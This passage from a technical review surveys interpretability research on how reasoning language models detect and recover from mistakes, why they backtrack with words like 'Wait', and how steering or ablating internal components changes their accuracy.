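A probe distinguished the two kinds of run almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. However, it may have done so without detecting recovery, because only one kind of run has a mistake and a text by GPT-5 in its context. Phan and colleagues therefore applied the probe to runs in which the model had not recovered. It classified 64 to 68% of these as recoveries, compared with about 99% of the genuine ones. They regard 64 to 68% as close to the 50% expected from guessing, but a probe that detected only recovery should have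 rejected nearly all of the failures. The probe probably responds in part to the planted text itself.

The team trained a second probe to separate recoveries from failures, and it had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. All of these runs contained a planted mistake, so the presence of a mistake alone can't explain the result. But the probe is still applied to the final answer, where the text already contains the corrected or uncorrected numbers.

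#### Steering towards doubt

Steering is a better test of what the vector does. Phan and colleagues added the vector to one layer, with α = 1 to strengthen the supposed critique and α = −1 to weaken it. They gave the models written solutions and asked for the position of the first mistake, if there was one. The solutions came from ProcessBench, which consists of mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers several kinds of logical task. The table gives accuracy over all solutions, including those without a mistake.

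| Model | ProcessBench, α = −1 | None | α = 1 | BIG-Bench Mistake, α = −1 | None | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% | 78.7% | 81.2% | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.9% |
| R1-8B | 39.0% | 40.5% | 43.0% | 20.5% | 25.6% | 32.9% |
| R1-14B | 70.5% | 72.1% | 73.8% | 51.7% | 53.4% | 54.7% |
| R1-32B | 73.0% | 75.7% | 77.9% | 52.1% | 54.9% | 57.3% |

Most of the changes are small, but all sixteen go in the expected direction. Steering with the vector for the word "wrong" had no such consistent effect. The critique vector also made some models, including Qwen3-4B, more likely to reject correct solutions, so part of its effect is a general bias toward finding errors. Overall accuracy still rose, which suggests that this bias isn't the whole effect.

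The vector affected recovery from planted mistakes more. Qwen3-4B normally reached the right answer on 77% of these GSM8K problems. Adding the vector raised that share to nearly 90%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to just over 50%.

On problems without inserted mistakes, adding the vector had little effect. Accuracy on MATH500 changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, and no model solved more than two additional problems in either of two AIME competitions. The one larger gain was for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, from 57.7% to 62.9%. That gain is hard to interpret because the paper reports elsewhere that the same model solves 96% of these problems.

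### A direction at the mistaken token

Phan's vector comes from the final answer, so it doesn't show whether anything changes when the mistake first appears. An informal, non-peer-reviewed experiment on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B tested this by cutting off the model's solutions to MATH problems about halfway and changing the last number before the cut. If the model registers the change, it should become more likely to continue with a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Actually".

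This produced about 49,000 pairs of texts, with and without the changed number. In 44% of the pairs, the change raised the scores of such words by a clear margin. Averaging the difference between the hidden states at layer 20 over these pairs alone gave a direction. Patching only the component along this direction reproduced most of the effect on those words.

The direction became active at the changed number, before the model could comment on it. Holding it at a high value made the model correct statements that contained no mistake, while holding it at a low value made the model leave real mistakes uncorrected, even outside mathematics, such as a wrong capital city. Most of the effect on the next word went through later layers, so the direction does more than promote the word "Wait".

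The direction was also active at some mistakes that the model made in its own, unaltered solutions and never corrected. The strongest activation the author found was at one of these mistakes. A sign of error can therefore appear without a correction. But the author didn't measure how often the direction is inactive at mistakes or active at correct steps.

The synthetic data also leave open what the direction represents. An arbitrary number in the middle of a calculation is not only wrong but also one the model would hardly ever have written there, so a signal for surprising text would respond to it too. Because the author selected pairs in which the model was already inclined to turn back, the direction may also represent that inclination as much as the mistake.

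### Why a model can add but not check a sum

Neither direction shows how a model compares a written result with the right one. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) shows this for very simple arithmetic problems. The team gave four small models problems such as "Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more", each followed by a solution. The models had to complete the sentence "The above reasoning is" with a word such as "valid" or "invalid".

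The solution states the total in both the sum and the conclusion, so the researchers could plant a wrong number in either place or in both. The table shows how often the models judged a pair of solutions correctly, rejecting the one with a mistake and accepting the one without.

| Faulty solution | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples | 61% | 99% | 88% | 90% |
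| 5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples | 59% | 99% | 86% | 89% |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples | 12% | 3% | 12% | 41% |

When the researchers cut the text off after "5 + 8 =", all four models always continued with the right sum. Yet they mostly accepted a wrong sum if the conclusion repeated it. The mathematics model did best of the four when the sum and the conclusion differed, but worst when they matched.

#### Heads that compare digits

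Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to attention heads they call consistency heads. They used a fast approximation to activation patching that estimates the effect of every connection between components from a few runs. In each model, between 100 and 900 connections (less than 0.1% of the total) were enough to reproduce the normal preference between "valid" and "invalid". Most of the important connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the number in the conclusion.

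Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, and its consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13. It processes "13" as two tokens, "1" and "3". In a correct solution where the sum and the conclusion are both 13, head 2 of layer 12 links each digit of the conclusion to the matching digit of the sum. If the sum is changed to 16 but the conclusion is still 13, the head links only the first digits. If both are changed to 16, the digits match again, and the head links them as it does in the correct solution.

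To test whether these heads matter, the researchers took solutions with 16 in both places and gave six consistency heads the attention pattern from a solution in which the numbers differed. The model then detected far more of the mistakes. But they also multiplied the pattern by about 3. Attention weights normally sum to one, so this gave the heads much more influence than they could have on their own.

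#### The right sum arrives too late

The model computes 13, but in later layers than the comparison. Probes could reliably decode the correct sum only in the upper layers, where most of the components that compute it are also found. A head in layer 12 can't use a sum that first appears around layer 20, even if the model computed that sum several words earlier.

Bertolazzi's team tested this explanation by creating the missing connection. They took the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum, where the model predicts the second digit, and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. The state at the "1" of "16" presumably contains the prediction "3", so adding it at the "6" makes the right digit available to the layers that compare numbers.

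In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised accuracy on the repeated mistake by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy didn't drop markedly when only the sum was wrong. Two of the other models also improved a lot, but Llama improved only modestly. These gains support the account of the timing, but they don't prove that the delay is the only obstacle, because the intervention inserts a late state where the model never normally has one.

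The models in this experiment had to judge the solution immediately. A model that writes the sum again avoids the delay, because the new result is then in the text and available from the first layer onwards. The R1 models redid the sum in their final answers without having to detect the mistake first, which could be why they so often answered correctly after wrong reasoning. Nobody has tested this connection directly.

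### Checking an answer against a target

In some tasks a model can check its answer without redoing anything, because the prompt includes the target result. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses one such task, the numbers game CountDown, in which a player might have to combine 20, 14 and 40 to make 28. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on this game by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. The model learned to try one combination after another, marking each with "(this works)" or with "not" and the target number.

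The team examined the check at a fixed point, the model's choice between "this" and "not". Just before that choice, a linear probe distinguished successful from unsuccessful attempts with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding the probe's directions to the hidden states could make the model accept a wrong attempt or reject a right one.

#### Three heads in layer 17

Lee and colleagues expected some attention heads to attend back to the target. They found that 33 of the 576 heads put at least 10% of their attention on it when the model reached the right number. All but one of the 33 were in layer 22 or earlier of the model's 36 layers.

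From about layer 18 on, depending on the result of the comparison, some neurons in the feed-forward layers add a vector that promotes tokens like "correct" and "success", and others add one that promotes tokens like "failed", often in Chinese.

The team disabled the 33 heads on 300 problems that the model had solved. The model then almost always marked the right combination as wrong and went on searching. Disabling only heads 10, 11 and 14 of layer 17 had nearly the same effect and left the "success" neurons mostly inactive. The model has to read the target to compare a number with it, so some effect was expected. The more informative result is that three heads do so much of the comparison. Disabling other small sets of heads had a similar effect, however, so these three aren't the complete circuit.

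Disabling the "success" neurons alone made the model less confident, but it usually still wrote "this works". Surprisingly, disabling the "failure" neurons as well was more effective at preventing this. Lee's team attributes this to the model's activation function, which gives inactive neurons a slightly negative value instead of zero. Multiplying a failure vector by a negative number makes it point towards success, so inactive "failure" neurons also push the model towards "this works".

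#### Other models

The original Qwen2.5-3B, which had not been trained on CountDown, could play the game when shown five worked examples. Disabling the 33 heads disrupted its checks too, but the three heads mattered less than in the trained model. The training may have concentrated an existing mechanism in fewer heads.

In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, the smallest set the team reports contains 351 heads. Even with these heads disabled, the model typically rejected a right answer at first, then corrected itself in a sentence beginning "Wait".

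This type of check is also narrow, because it only compares a result with a target. In the paper's example, the model calculates 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6 and marks the attempt "not 28", which is correct despite the wrong calculation. The comparison can't detect such a mistake unless the correct result would have matched the target. Lee and colleagues distinguish this type of check from those that rely on general knowledge, which most reasoning needs, and can only speculate that the two share some mechanisms.

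### Does a planted mistake resemble a real one?

Phan and colleagues also ran their models on the same problems without planted mistakes. When the reasoning went wrong by itself, the models seldom reached the right answer. On GSM8K, they did so in 0.2 to 1.9% of all runs, or 5 to 11% of the runs with wrong reasoning. With planted mistakes, the corresponding share was at least 35% for Qwen3-4B and at least 55% for the R1 models.

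The gap exaggerates the difference between planted mistakes and the model's own, because the two groups contain different problems. Phan's team planted mistakes in every problem, including the many that a model would otherwise have solved. A model's own mistakes occur mostly in problems that are hard for it, where a second attempt is also likely to fail. The comparison also leaves out the model's own mistakes that it corrected before the end of its reasoning, since those runs count as correct.

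But there is good reason to expect models to respond differently to planted mistakes than to their own. All four models in *The Validation Gap* could compute the right sum, so the planted 16 conflicted with a result available inside the model. When a model miscalculates by itself, the wrong number in the text may be the one it computed. Nothing inside the model then conflicts with that number, and recalculating the same way may repeat the mistake. Recalculating also won't help if the model has misread the question.

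Some of a model's own mistakes should be more like planted ones. Software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so it sometimes picks an unlikely wrong digit even though the model gave the correct one a higher probability. The model could then detect the conflict in much the same way as with a planted number.

A fairer test would use problems that a model usually solves but sometimes gets wrong. Researchers could insert the wrong steps from its failed attempts into new attempts at the same problems, and compare the results with those for arbitrary wrong numbers inserted in the same places. They could also record the probability the model originally assigned to each wrong step. If detection depends on surprise, the model should miss the mistakes to which it assigned a high probability and catch the others.

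## "Wait": what makes a reasoning model turn back, and whether it helps

Reasoning models write "Wait" and "Actually" even when nobody has planted a mistake. Researchers call it backtracking when a model interrupts its reasoning to revise or recheck an earlier step, or to try another approach. Asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 20 are divisible by 2 or 3, a model might write (the example is invented):

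> Ten of them are divisible by 2 and six by 3, so that makes 16. Wait, I've counted 6, 12 and 18 twice. So it's 16 − 3 = 13. Let me double-check by listing them: 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20. Yes, 13.

The "Wait" corrects an error, while the double-check only confirms the result and costs extra tokens.

### How common is backtracking?

How often reasoning models turn back depends on what researchers count. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, counted revisions of intermediate steps and found them in 3 to 10% of the chunks of reasoning, often close together. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label four open models' solutions to maths problems, and counted every step in which a model comments on its own reasoning. By this broader definition, the share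 was often about a third or more.

In one of these models, Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58% of reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and roughly 85 to 95% of those rechecks only confirmed it. The models also did not reflect more on harder problems. All four had their highest share of reflective steps on MATH500, which is easier than the AIME competitions in the same test.

Other studies count words such as "wait", which is a cruder measure. *Oops, Wait* (2026) compares where "wait" appears with the point where the probability of the answer suddenly rises. The word usually introduces a new consideration before that point and a check or restatement after it. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a long list of such phrases, but only to compare conditions, not to count real revisions.

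The ICLR study also tested how well backtracking can be predicted. Surface features of the text reached an AUROC of up to 0.80. Linear probes on hidden states caught up to 47% of the backtracking chunks while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. According to the abstract, the probes were better both at detecting backtracking and at predicting it one step ahead, but the two figures are different measures and can't be compared directly. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 would correspond to catching about 32% at the same false alarm rate, which would make the probes' advantage clear but moderate.

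If 50 of 1,000 chunks contained backtracking, the best probe would catch about 24 of them and wrongly flag about 48 others.

### A direction the base model already has

If hidden states contain a sign that the model is about to turn back, changing them might make it turn back. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. DeepSeek made it by training the base model Llama-3.1-8B on chains of thought from its larger model, R1.

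Ward's team collected 300 solutions by the distilled model and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran the base model on the same texts and recorded its hidden states at layer 10, between 13 and 8 tokens before each instance of backtracking. That is usually the beginning of the previous sentence, so the model had not yet processed the word "Wait". The steering vector is

v = average state shortly before backtracking − average state over all the sampled positions.

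Adding v to the hidden states of the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector computed from the distilled model's own states had about the same effect, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. But neither vector made the base model backtrack.

The layer-10 vector seems to represent something that later layers of the distilled model convert into backtracking. It does not directly promote the word "Wait", since it did not noticeably favour "wait" or "but" when the researchers converted it into token scores with the logit lens. Vectors from later layers of the distilled model did favour these words but were less effective for steering. The base model represents the same thing but does not convert it into backtracking. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training repurposed an existing representation instead of creating the whole mechanism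 from scratch.

It is unclear what the vector represents. The base model was reading text written in the distilled model's style, and the sentence before a "Wait" may already sound hesitant, so the vector could partly represent tone. Adding random noise to the hidden states also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, though less than adding v did, so some of the effect may be a general reaction to disturbed hidden states.

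The vector is also a poor predictor of backtracking. It is active through much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks when the vector is inactive. Ward's team suspects that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They studied only one reasoning model.

### Is the signal a lack of confidence?

A model might turn back because it has low confidence in its answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) looked for this link in three open 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They examined the sentences where a model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop. In 84 to 89% of the solutions, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but stated it 5 to 9 times on average.

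After each of these sentences, the researchers added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the average rating from the model's probabilities for the digits. They then subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings.

Adding this confidence direction at the end of an answer lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or similar by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. When steering began at an answer in the middle of the solution and continued from there, adding the direction removed about four later statements of an answer and subtracting it added nearly five, with little loss of accuracy.

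For comparison, Cheng and colleagues computed a second direction from the difference between final answers and earlier ones. It affected backtracking about as strongly as the confidence direction but barely changed the stated confidence. The confidence direction therefore does more than make the model stop.

However, without steering, the models' stated confidence correlated only weakly with stopping, at 0.15 overall and 0.22 within a solution. The highest possible values were a little below 0.6. Confidence can influence the choice to turn back, but either other factors matter more or the rating is a poor measure of the model's internal confidence.

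### The pivot circuit

*Backtracking is Decorative*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, claims to have found the complete circuit. Only an abstract seems to be public, and it gives no accuracy figures or sample sizes.

According to the abstract, the model settles on the change of direction, or pivot, before it writes the interrupting word. Removing the internal signal that drives the pivot cut backtracking roughly in half without changing how often the answers were right. This held for several families of models, in mathematics and elsewhere. In one model, the researchers divided the circuit into four parts:

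- **Sensor:** an input to the circuit. The abstract does not specify what it detects.
- **Evaluator:** represents whether the reasoning so far is correct.
- **Gate:** combines the sensor and the evaluator.
- **Actuator:** produces the word that begins the pivot.

The sensor, evaluator and actuator already exist in the base model, and reinforcement learning adds only the gate. This would explain why Ward's vector has no effect on the base model, which would have these three parts but nothing to connect them. But the explanation fits only loosely, because Ward's model learned from R1's solutions rather than by reinforcement learning.

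The gate is spread over many directions in the residual stream. Intervening on many directions at once could reproduce its effect, but steering along a few could not. Ward and Cheng each changed backtracking with a single direction. This does not necessarily contradict the finding, because a single direction could act on one of the gate's inputs, or bypass the gate, without reproducing how the gate combines its inputs.

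If the account is right, the model uses an internal estimate of correctness to control its reasoning, a possibility that the steering experiments by Yuan and colleagues left open. But the gate's sign depends on the domain, which presumably means that the same estimate can encourage backtracking on one kind of problem and discourage it on another. That would be strange for a simple error-correction mechanism.

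"Decorative" is also too strong a word for the result in the abstract, because half of the backtracking remained. A model that checks the same result several times can lose half of the checks and still catch a mistake. It might also correct the mistake in its final answer without comment, as the models that Phan and colleagues tested often did. Even if a trained model no longer needs to backtrack so much, backtracking may have helped it find right answers during training.

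### What happens when models check less

Long and colleagues suppressed more of the checking and did find a drawback. They trained a small classifier to detect when a model starts to recheck a result. Whenever the classifier detected this, they inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking and that the model would move on to the next step.

They also tried a selective version, which compares each new recheck with the 30 most similar ones in a collection of 10,000 past rechecks and inserts the sentence only if more than 80% of those 30 had found no error. The table gives the average changes over five sets of maths problems, with accuracy in percentage points.

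| Model | All rechecks: accuracy | All rechecks: length | Selected rechecks: accuracy | Selected rechecks: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 | −11% | +0.5 | −9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.5 | −11% | −0.9 | −8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 | −13% | +0.6 | −9% |

Suppressing every detected recheck lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and problem set. The loss is small but too consistent to be chance. Some of it may come from the sentence inserted to suppress each recheck rather than from the missing check, because that sentence states that the result is fine, which could mislead the model when the result is wrong.

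The selective version saved most of the same tokens with little or no loss in performance, which means many of the rechecks were unnecessary. It is hard to say how many, because the estimates differ. GPT-5 judged about 30% of the rechecks in the collection of past rechecks necessary, compared with 5 to 15% in the earlier count. The share seems to depend on the problems, the labelling or both.

A harsher method is to stop the model at its first answer, which also prevents it from trying another approach. Long's team cites a 2025 result by Kang and colleagues in which this method shortened Qwen3-8B's solutions by 30% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

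Experiments that change hidden states give less clear results. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) suppressed a feature associated with checking an answer in more than one way. Solutions became 14% shorter, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 46.7% to 43.3%. The competition has 30 problems, so the drop is one problem if the model attempted each once. Even a larger drop would be hard to interpret, because *Reflection Steering* (2026) suggests that a direction for reflection may also contain signals the model needs for ordinary reasoning. Removing it could therefore do harm even if the reflection itself was useless.

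#### It depends on the task

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on both direct solutions and solutions with backtracking. The first token of the reasoning, such as "Okay" or "Let", strongly influenced which style the model used. Backtracking hurt performance on factual questions but helped on arithmetic with altered rules. This seems plausible, since rethinking can catch a calculation that used the usual rules by mistake but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

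Comparing solutions with more and less backtracking can't show whether backtracking helps. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analysed 6,000 solutions to AIME problems by Qwen3-8B. The wrong solutions contained more revisions and more late bursts of revision. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) also found that accuracy was lower when retractions were frequent. But hard problems lead to both more revisions and more errors, so this pattern could appear even if every revision helped.

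Switching answers can also correlate with higher accuracy. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason by repeatedly updating hidden states, without writing out their steps. The models were 34% more accurate on questions where they switched answers than on questions where they did not. The paper credits the switching, but the two groups contain different questions, so the difference doesn't show that switching helps.

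#### What training to turn back adds

A model may still need to be able to backtrack, even if most of its backtracking is unnecessary. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) argues this using a simplified setting in which reasoning is a search for a path through a graph. A model trained only on shortest paths never sees a wrong turn, so it may not learn how to return from one, and its search can take exponentially long. Reinforcement learning lets the model practise backtracking on its own failed paths. The proof and experiments concern this artificial setting, not language models solving ordinary problems.

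*BODHI* (2026) tested real models by adding a step from an unrelated line of reasoning to a half-finished maths solution. Models trained by reinforcement learning reached the right answer more often than their distilled counterparts, by 4 to 7% for three models and 29% for Qwen2.5-32B. However, the test measured whether models recovered, which they can also do by ignoring the added step.

Training on examples of backtracking does not always help a model. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) trained small models from scratch on CountDown and Sudoku. Detailed examples could make a model wordy and limit it to the search method they showed. With further training by reinforcement learning, though, models trained to backtrack could discover more efficient strategies.

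These results are compatible with most backtracking being unnecessary. A model can need backtracking to recover from mistakes and still backtrack far too often on problems where it has made none.

### Do "reasoning features" track reasoning?

Some researchers have tried to improve answers by strengthening reflection instead of suppressing it. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reported gains from doing this with sparse features. They used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it reconstructs the hidden state it receives instead of a layer's output.

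To find features involved in reasoning, the team started from words. They compared R1's chains of thought with formal solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that were much more common in the chains of thought and that suggest hesitation, reflection or exploration. They then scored every feature:

score = share of activation near the ten words × evenness − share of activation elsewhere.

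A feature's share is its average activation divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. The evenness term lowers the scores of features that respond to only a few of the ten words. The team inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

Amplifying one of these features raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30, with the most common of four answers counted for each problem. Other features gave smaller gains on that test. On two larger tests, the best results were increases from 93.2% to 95.4% on MATH-500 and from 50% to 54% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The MATH-500 result is probably too favourable, because the researchers selected most of these features for their performance on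 that test.

The feature with the largest gain on AIME also made solutions slightly shorter on all three tests, so longer reflection can't explain the gain.

#### New features or old ones?

Galichin and colleagues found none of their 46 features in the base model, which seems to conflict with Ward's result on the same two models. But their method misses many features that are there. They counted a feature as present only if an autoencoder trained on the other model contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. Even when they adapted the base model's autoencoder to both the reasoning model and reasoning text, they recovered only 51 to 60% of the 46 features.

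Ward's vector comes from layer 10 and is active through much of the text, whereas Galichin's features come from layer 19 and are active only occasionally. The base model could contain an early signal, and training could add features in later layers that depend on it.

#### Features that respond to a few words

Galichin's team chose the features because they were active near words typical of reasoning, so that activity can't show that the features represent reasoning. A feature that only detects "wait" and similar words could also score well.

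Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that sparse autoencoders tend to find such features. Suppose a hidden state contains a signal of size 3 in a single direction for the word "wait". The signal for the reasoning itself also has a total size of 3, but it is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.3 in each, because reasoning can take many forms. The penalty that keeps activations sparse might reduce every component by 1 and set anything smaller than 1 to zero. The "wait" signal would then survive with a size of 2, while nearly all of the reasoning signal would disappear. Real autoencoders are more complicated, so this example only shows how the problem could arise.

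To test for it, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features in each model and layer that best distinguished reasoning text from ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activated each feature into the web text. This raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. That range includes weak effects, and the team counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, the effect was large for 23 to 66% of the features.

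For features that didn't respond to the inserted words, Gemini 3 Pro tried to write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that strongly activated the feature, and a paraphrase of real reasoning that hardly activated it. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

This is good evidence that differences in activation between reasoning and other text don't identify reasoning features. But the criteria are very strict. A feature for doubt should arguably respond when someone inserts "wait" into a text, and a language model given up to ten rounds to search might find counterexamples for almost any feature. It would help to know how many uncontroversial features, such as one for Texas, would pass the same test.

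Ma's team also amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B, and none improved accuracy. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but amplifying one feature reduced accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%. A drop that large suggests that the steering disrupted the model, so the result is weak evidence about what the feature represents.

Ma and colleagues used Galichin's autoencoder for one of their models, and 59 to 77% of the features they selected from it responded to inserted words. But they didn't test the 46 features directly, because they selected features by a different method. A direct test could show whether those features respond to backtracking or to the words that usually signal it. One version of the divisibility example would replace "Wait, I've counted 6, 12 and 18 twice" with "That total includes 6, 12 and 18 twice", and another would put "Wait" in front of a sentence that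 revises nothing. A feature that tracks the revision should be active in the first version and inactive in the second.

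## Improving reasoning with what has been found inside the model

Erasing the remove tag restored missing objects to a model's answers, and stopping a model once a probe's confidence was high reduced the number of tokens it generated. However, steering along an error direction did not reliably make reasoning more accurate. Other researchers have looked for the exact point where a computation fails and tried to repair it there.

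### A fact that arrives too late

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such two-hop questions in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They concentrated on questions the model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. They removed questions the model could answer from a fragment such as "The spouse of Imagine is", since those require no intermediate step.

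To find out at which layer the intermediate name appears, the researchers copied the hidden state at "Imagine" into another prompt that leads the model to name and describe whatever the state represents. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, names like Lennon first became readable around layer 8 on average when the model answered correctly. The final answer became readable at the end of the original prompt around layer 17.

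Each layer has its own feed-forward part, so a later layer may not be able to recall a fact that an earlier one can. If Lennon's name appears too late, the hidden state may already have passed the layers that could have supplied his spouse. In Llama-3-8B, the intermediate name appeared three layers later in failures than in successes. The difference was smaller in the other models, and in two of the six the name appeared slightly earlier in failures.

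Back-patching tests the explanation more directly. Biran and colleagues ran a prompt, saved the hidden state at one position in a later layer, and inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer while running the prompt again. The state then passed through the layers in between a second time. For 32 to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. Bertolazzi's team later used a similar intervention to make a correct sum available early enough for the model to check a written sum against it.

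These percentages depend on picking the layer pair after seeing which one gives the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so one of them may produce the right answer by luck. The reported 100% survival of originally correct answers means only that at least one pair left each answer intact, and any fixed pair could still damage many of them. Biran and colleagues don't regard back-patching as a practical method and expect a chain of thought to work far better.

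### Where longer chains go wrong

Writing out the steps puts "John Lennon" into the text, where every layer can use it. But models that write out their steps still fail when a problem needs many more steps than they are used to, even if the rule stays the same. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this failure of "hop generalization", where a hop is one reasoning step. In one task, a coin starts heads up, 50 people in turn either flip it or leave it, and the model writes the coin's state after each person.

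With 50 people, Qwen2.5-7B got fewer than half of these problems right. Writing the wrong person's name at the start of a step caused 78.6% of its errors, far more than working out the coin's state incorrectly. The model seems to lose track of its position in the list, which may also be why the small transformer that wrote out its shuffles failed on longer sequences. In the other tasks too, one or two kinds of error caused most failures and became more common in longer problems.

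#### Heads that support the wrong answer

This gave the researchers a single token to examine, the wrong name. For ten correct and ten incorrect predictions, they set the output of one attention head at a time to zero at every position and measured how the probabilities changed.

In Qwen2.5-7B, some heads in early layers were necessary for any prediction, right or wrong. Apart from these, almost no heads supported both correct and incorrect predictions. Li and colleagues call the heads that supported incorrect predictions erroneous processing heads. Removing one of the most influential of these raised the probability of the right name by about 0.6 on average.

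The heads that write the answer, mostly in layers 20 to 26 of 28, overlap much more. Six of the top ten were the same for correct and incorrect predictions. When the model wrote the wrong name, the researchers converted the outputs of two such heads into token scores and found the right name close behind, with an average rank of 4.3 against 2.5 for the wrong one. After they removed an erroneous processing head, 14 of the 15 most important supporting heads were the same as in ordinary correct predictions, which suggests that the model had returned to its usual mechanism.

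"Erroneous" is a misleading name for these heads, because whether a head helps or harms can depend on the task. Qwen2.5-7B needs head 11 of layer 3 for any prediction in the coin task, yet the researchers remove it to repair errors in multiplication. Five of the model's eight candidates for removal are in the first layer, so removing any of those five changes the input to nearly the whole network. A successful repair shows that the head contributed to the error, but not where the model selected the wrong name.

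#### Removing a head while the model writes

The correction method, test-time correction of reasoning (TCR), works as follows:

1. Software monitors the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one token and grows as it spreads over more.
2. When the entropy exceeds 0.3, a separate language model with 0.5 billion parameters reads the text so far and ranks 8 to 10 candidate heads by how likely their removal is to correct the token.
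3. The main model predicts the token again without each of the top three heads in turn, and the most common prediction wins.

To train the small model, the researchers took errors from five tasks and tested which removals corrected them. They kept two other tasks, counting objects and counting students, for testing. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after TCR. Qwen3-8B was given longer problems than all the other models in multiplication and counting students. In counting objects, both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B were given longer problems than the rest. Qwen3-8B's long reasoning mode was off.

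| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 48.3 → 60.4 | 51.2 → 55.8 | 70.0 → 82.0 | 98.7 → 100 |
| Multiplication | 43.0 → 48.2 | 8.1 → 11.5 | 0 → 0 | 24.7 → 29.3 |
| Joining last letters of words | 11.7 → 16.2 | 53.1 → 56.1 | 81.0 → 82.3 | 67.5 → 68.0 |
| Following folder changes | 56.8 → 66.6 | 9.2 → 11.2 | 15.2 → 28.2 | 96.9 → 97.0 |
| Adding and subtracting | 39.2 → 46.0 | 1.0 → 4.0 | 22.9 → 39.4 | 92.7 → 93.6 |
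| Counting objects (new) | 52.0 → 56.0 | 30.9 → 45.0 | 68.8 → 67.8 | 85.0 → 88.1 |
| Counting students (new) | 41.1 → 46.0 | 72.0 → 76.0 | 4.5 → 7.8 | 98.0 → 99.0 |
| Average | 41.7 → 48.5 | 32.2 → 37.1 | 37.5 → 43.9 | 80.5 → 82.1 |

With about 100 problems per task, many individual gains could be due to chance, but accuracy rose in 26 of the 28 combinations and fell in only one. The choice of head also matters, since selecting one at random worked less well in the three tasks where the researchers tried it. Forbidding the model's first choice and sampling another token barely helped with coin flips and considerably hurt performance on multiplication and the folder task. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the correct tokens at the same positions raised its average only to 43.9%.

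Detection is the weakest part. When the researchers told the system exactly where the errors were, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose to about 61%. The model's entropy at wrong names in the coin task averaged only 0.097. Because entropy can't be negative, at most about a third of those errors could have exceeded the threshold of 0.3.

Li and colleagues describe TCR as lightweight, but every intervention requires running the small model and making three more predictions with the main one. If the head also has to be removed at all earlier positions, as in the analysis, the main model must reprocess the whole text each time as well.

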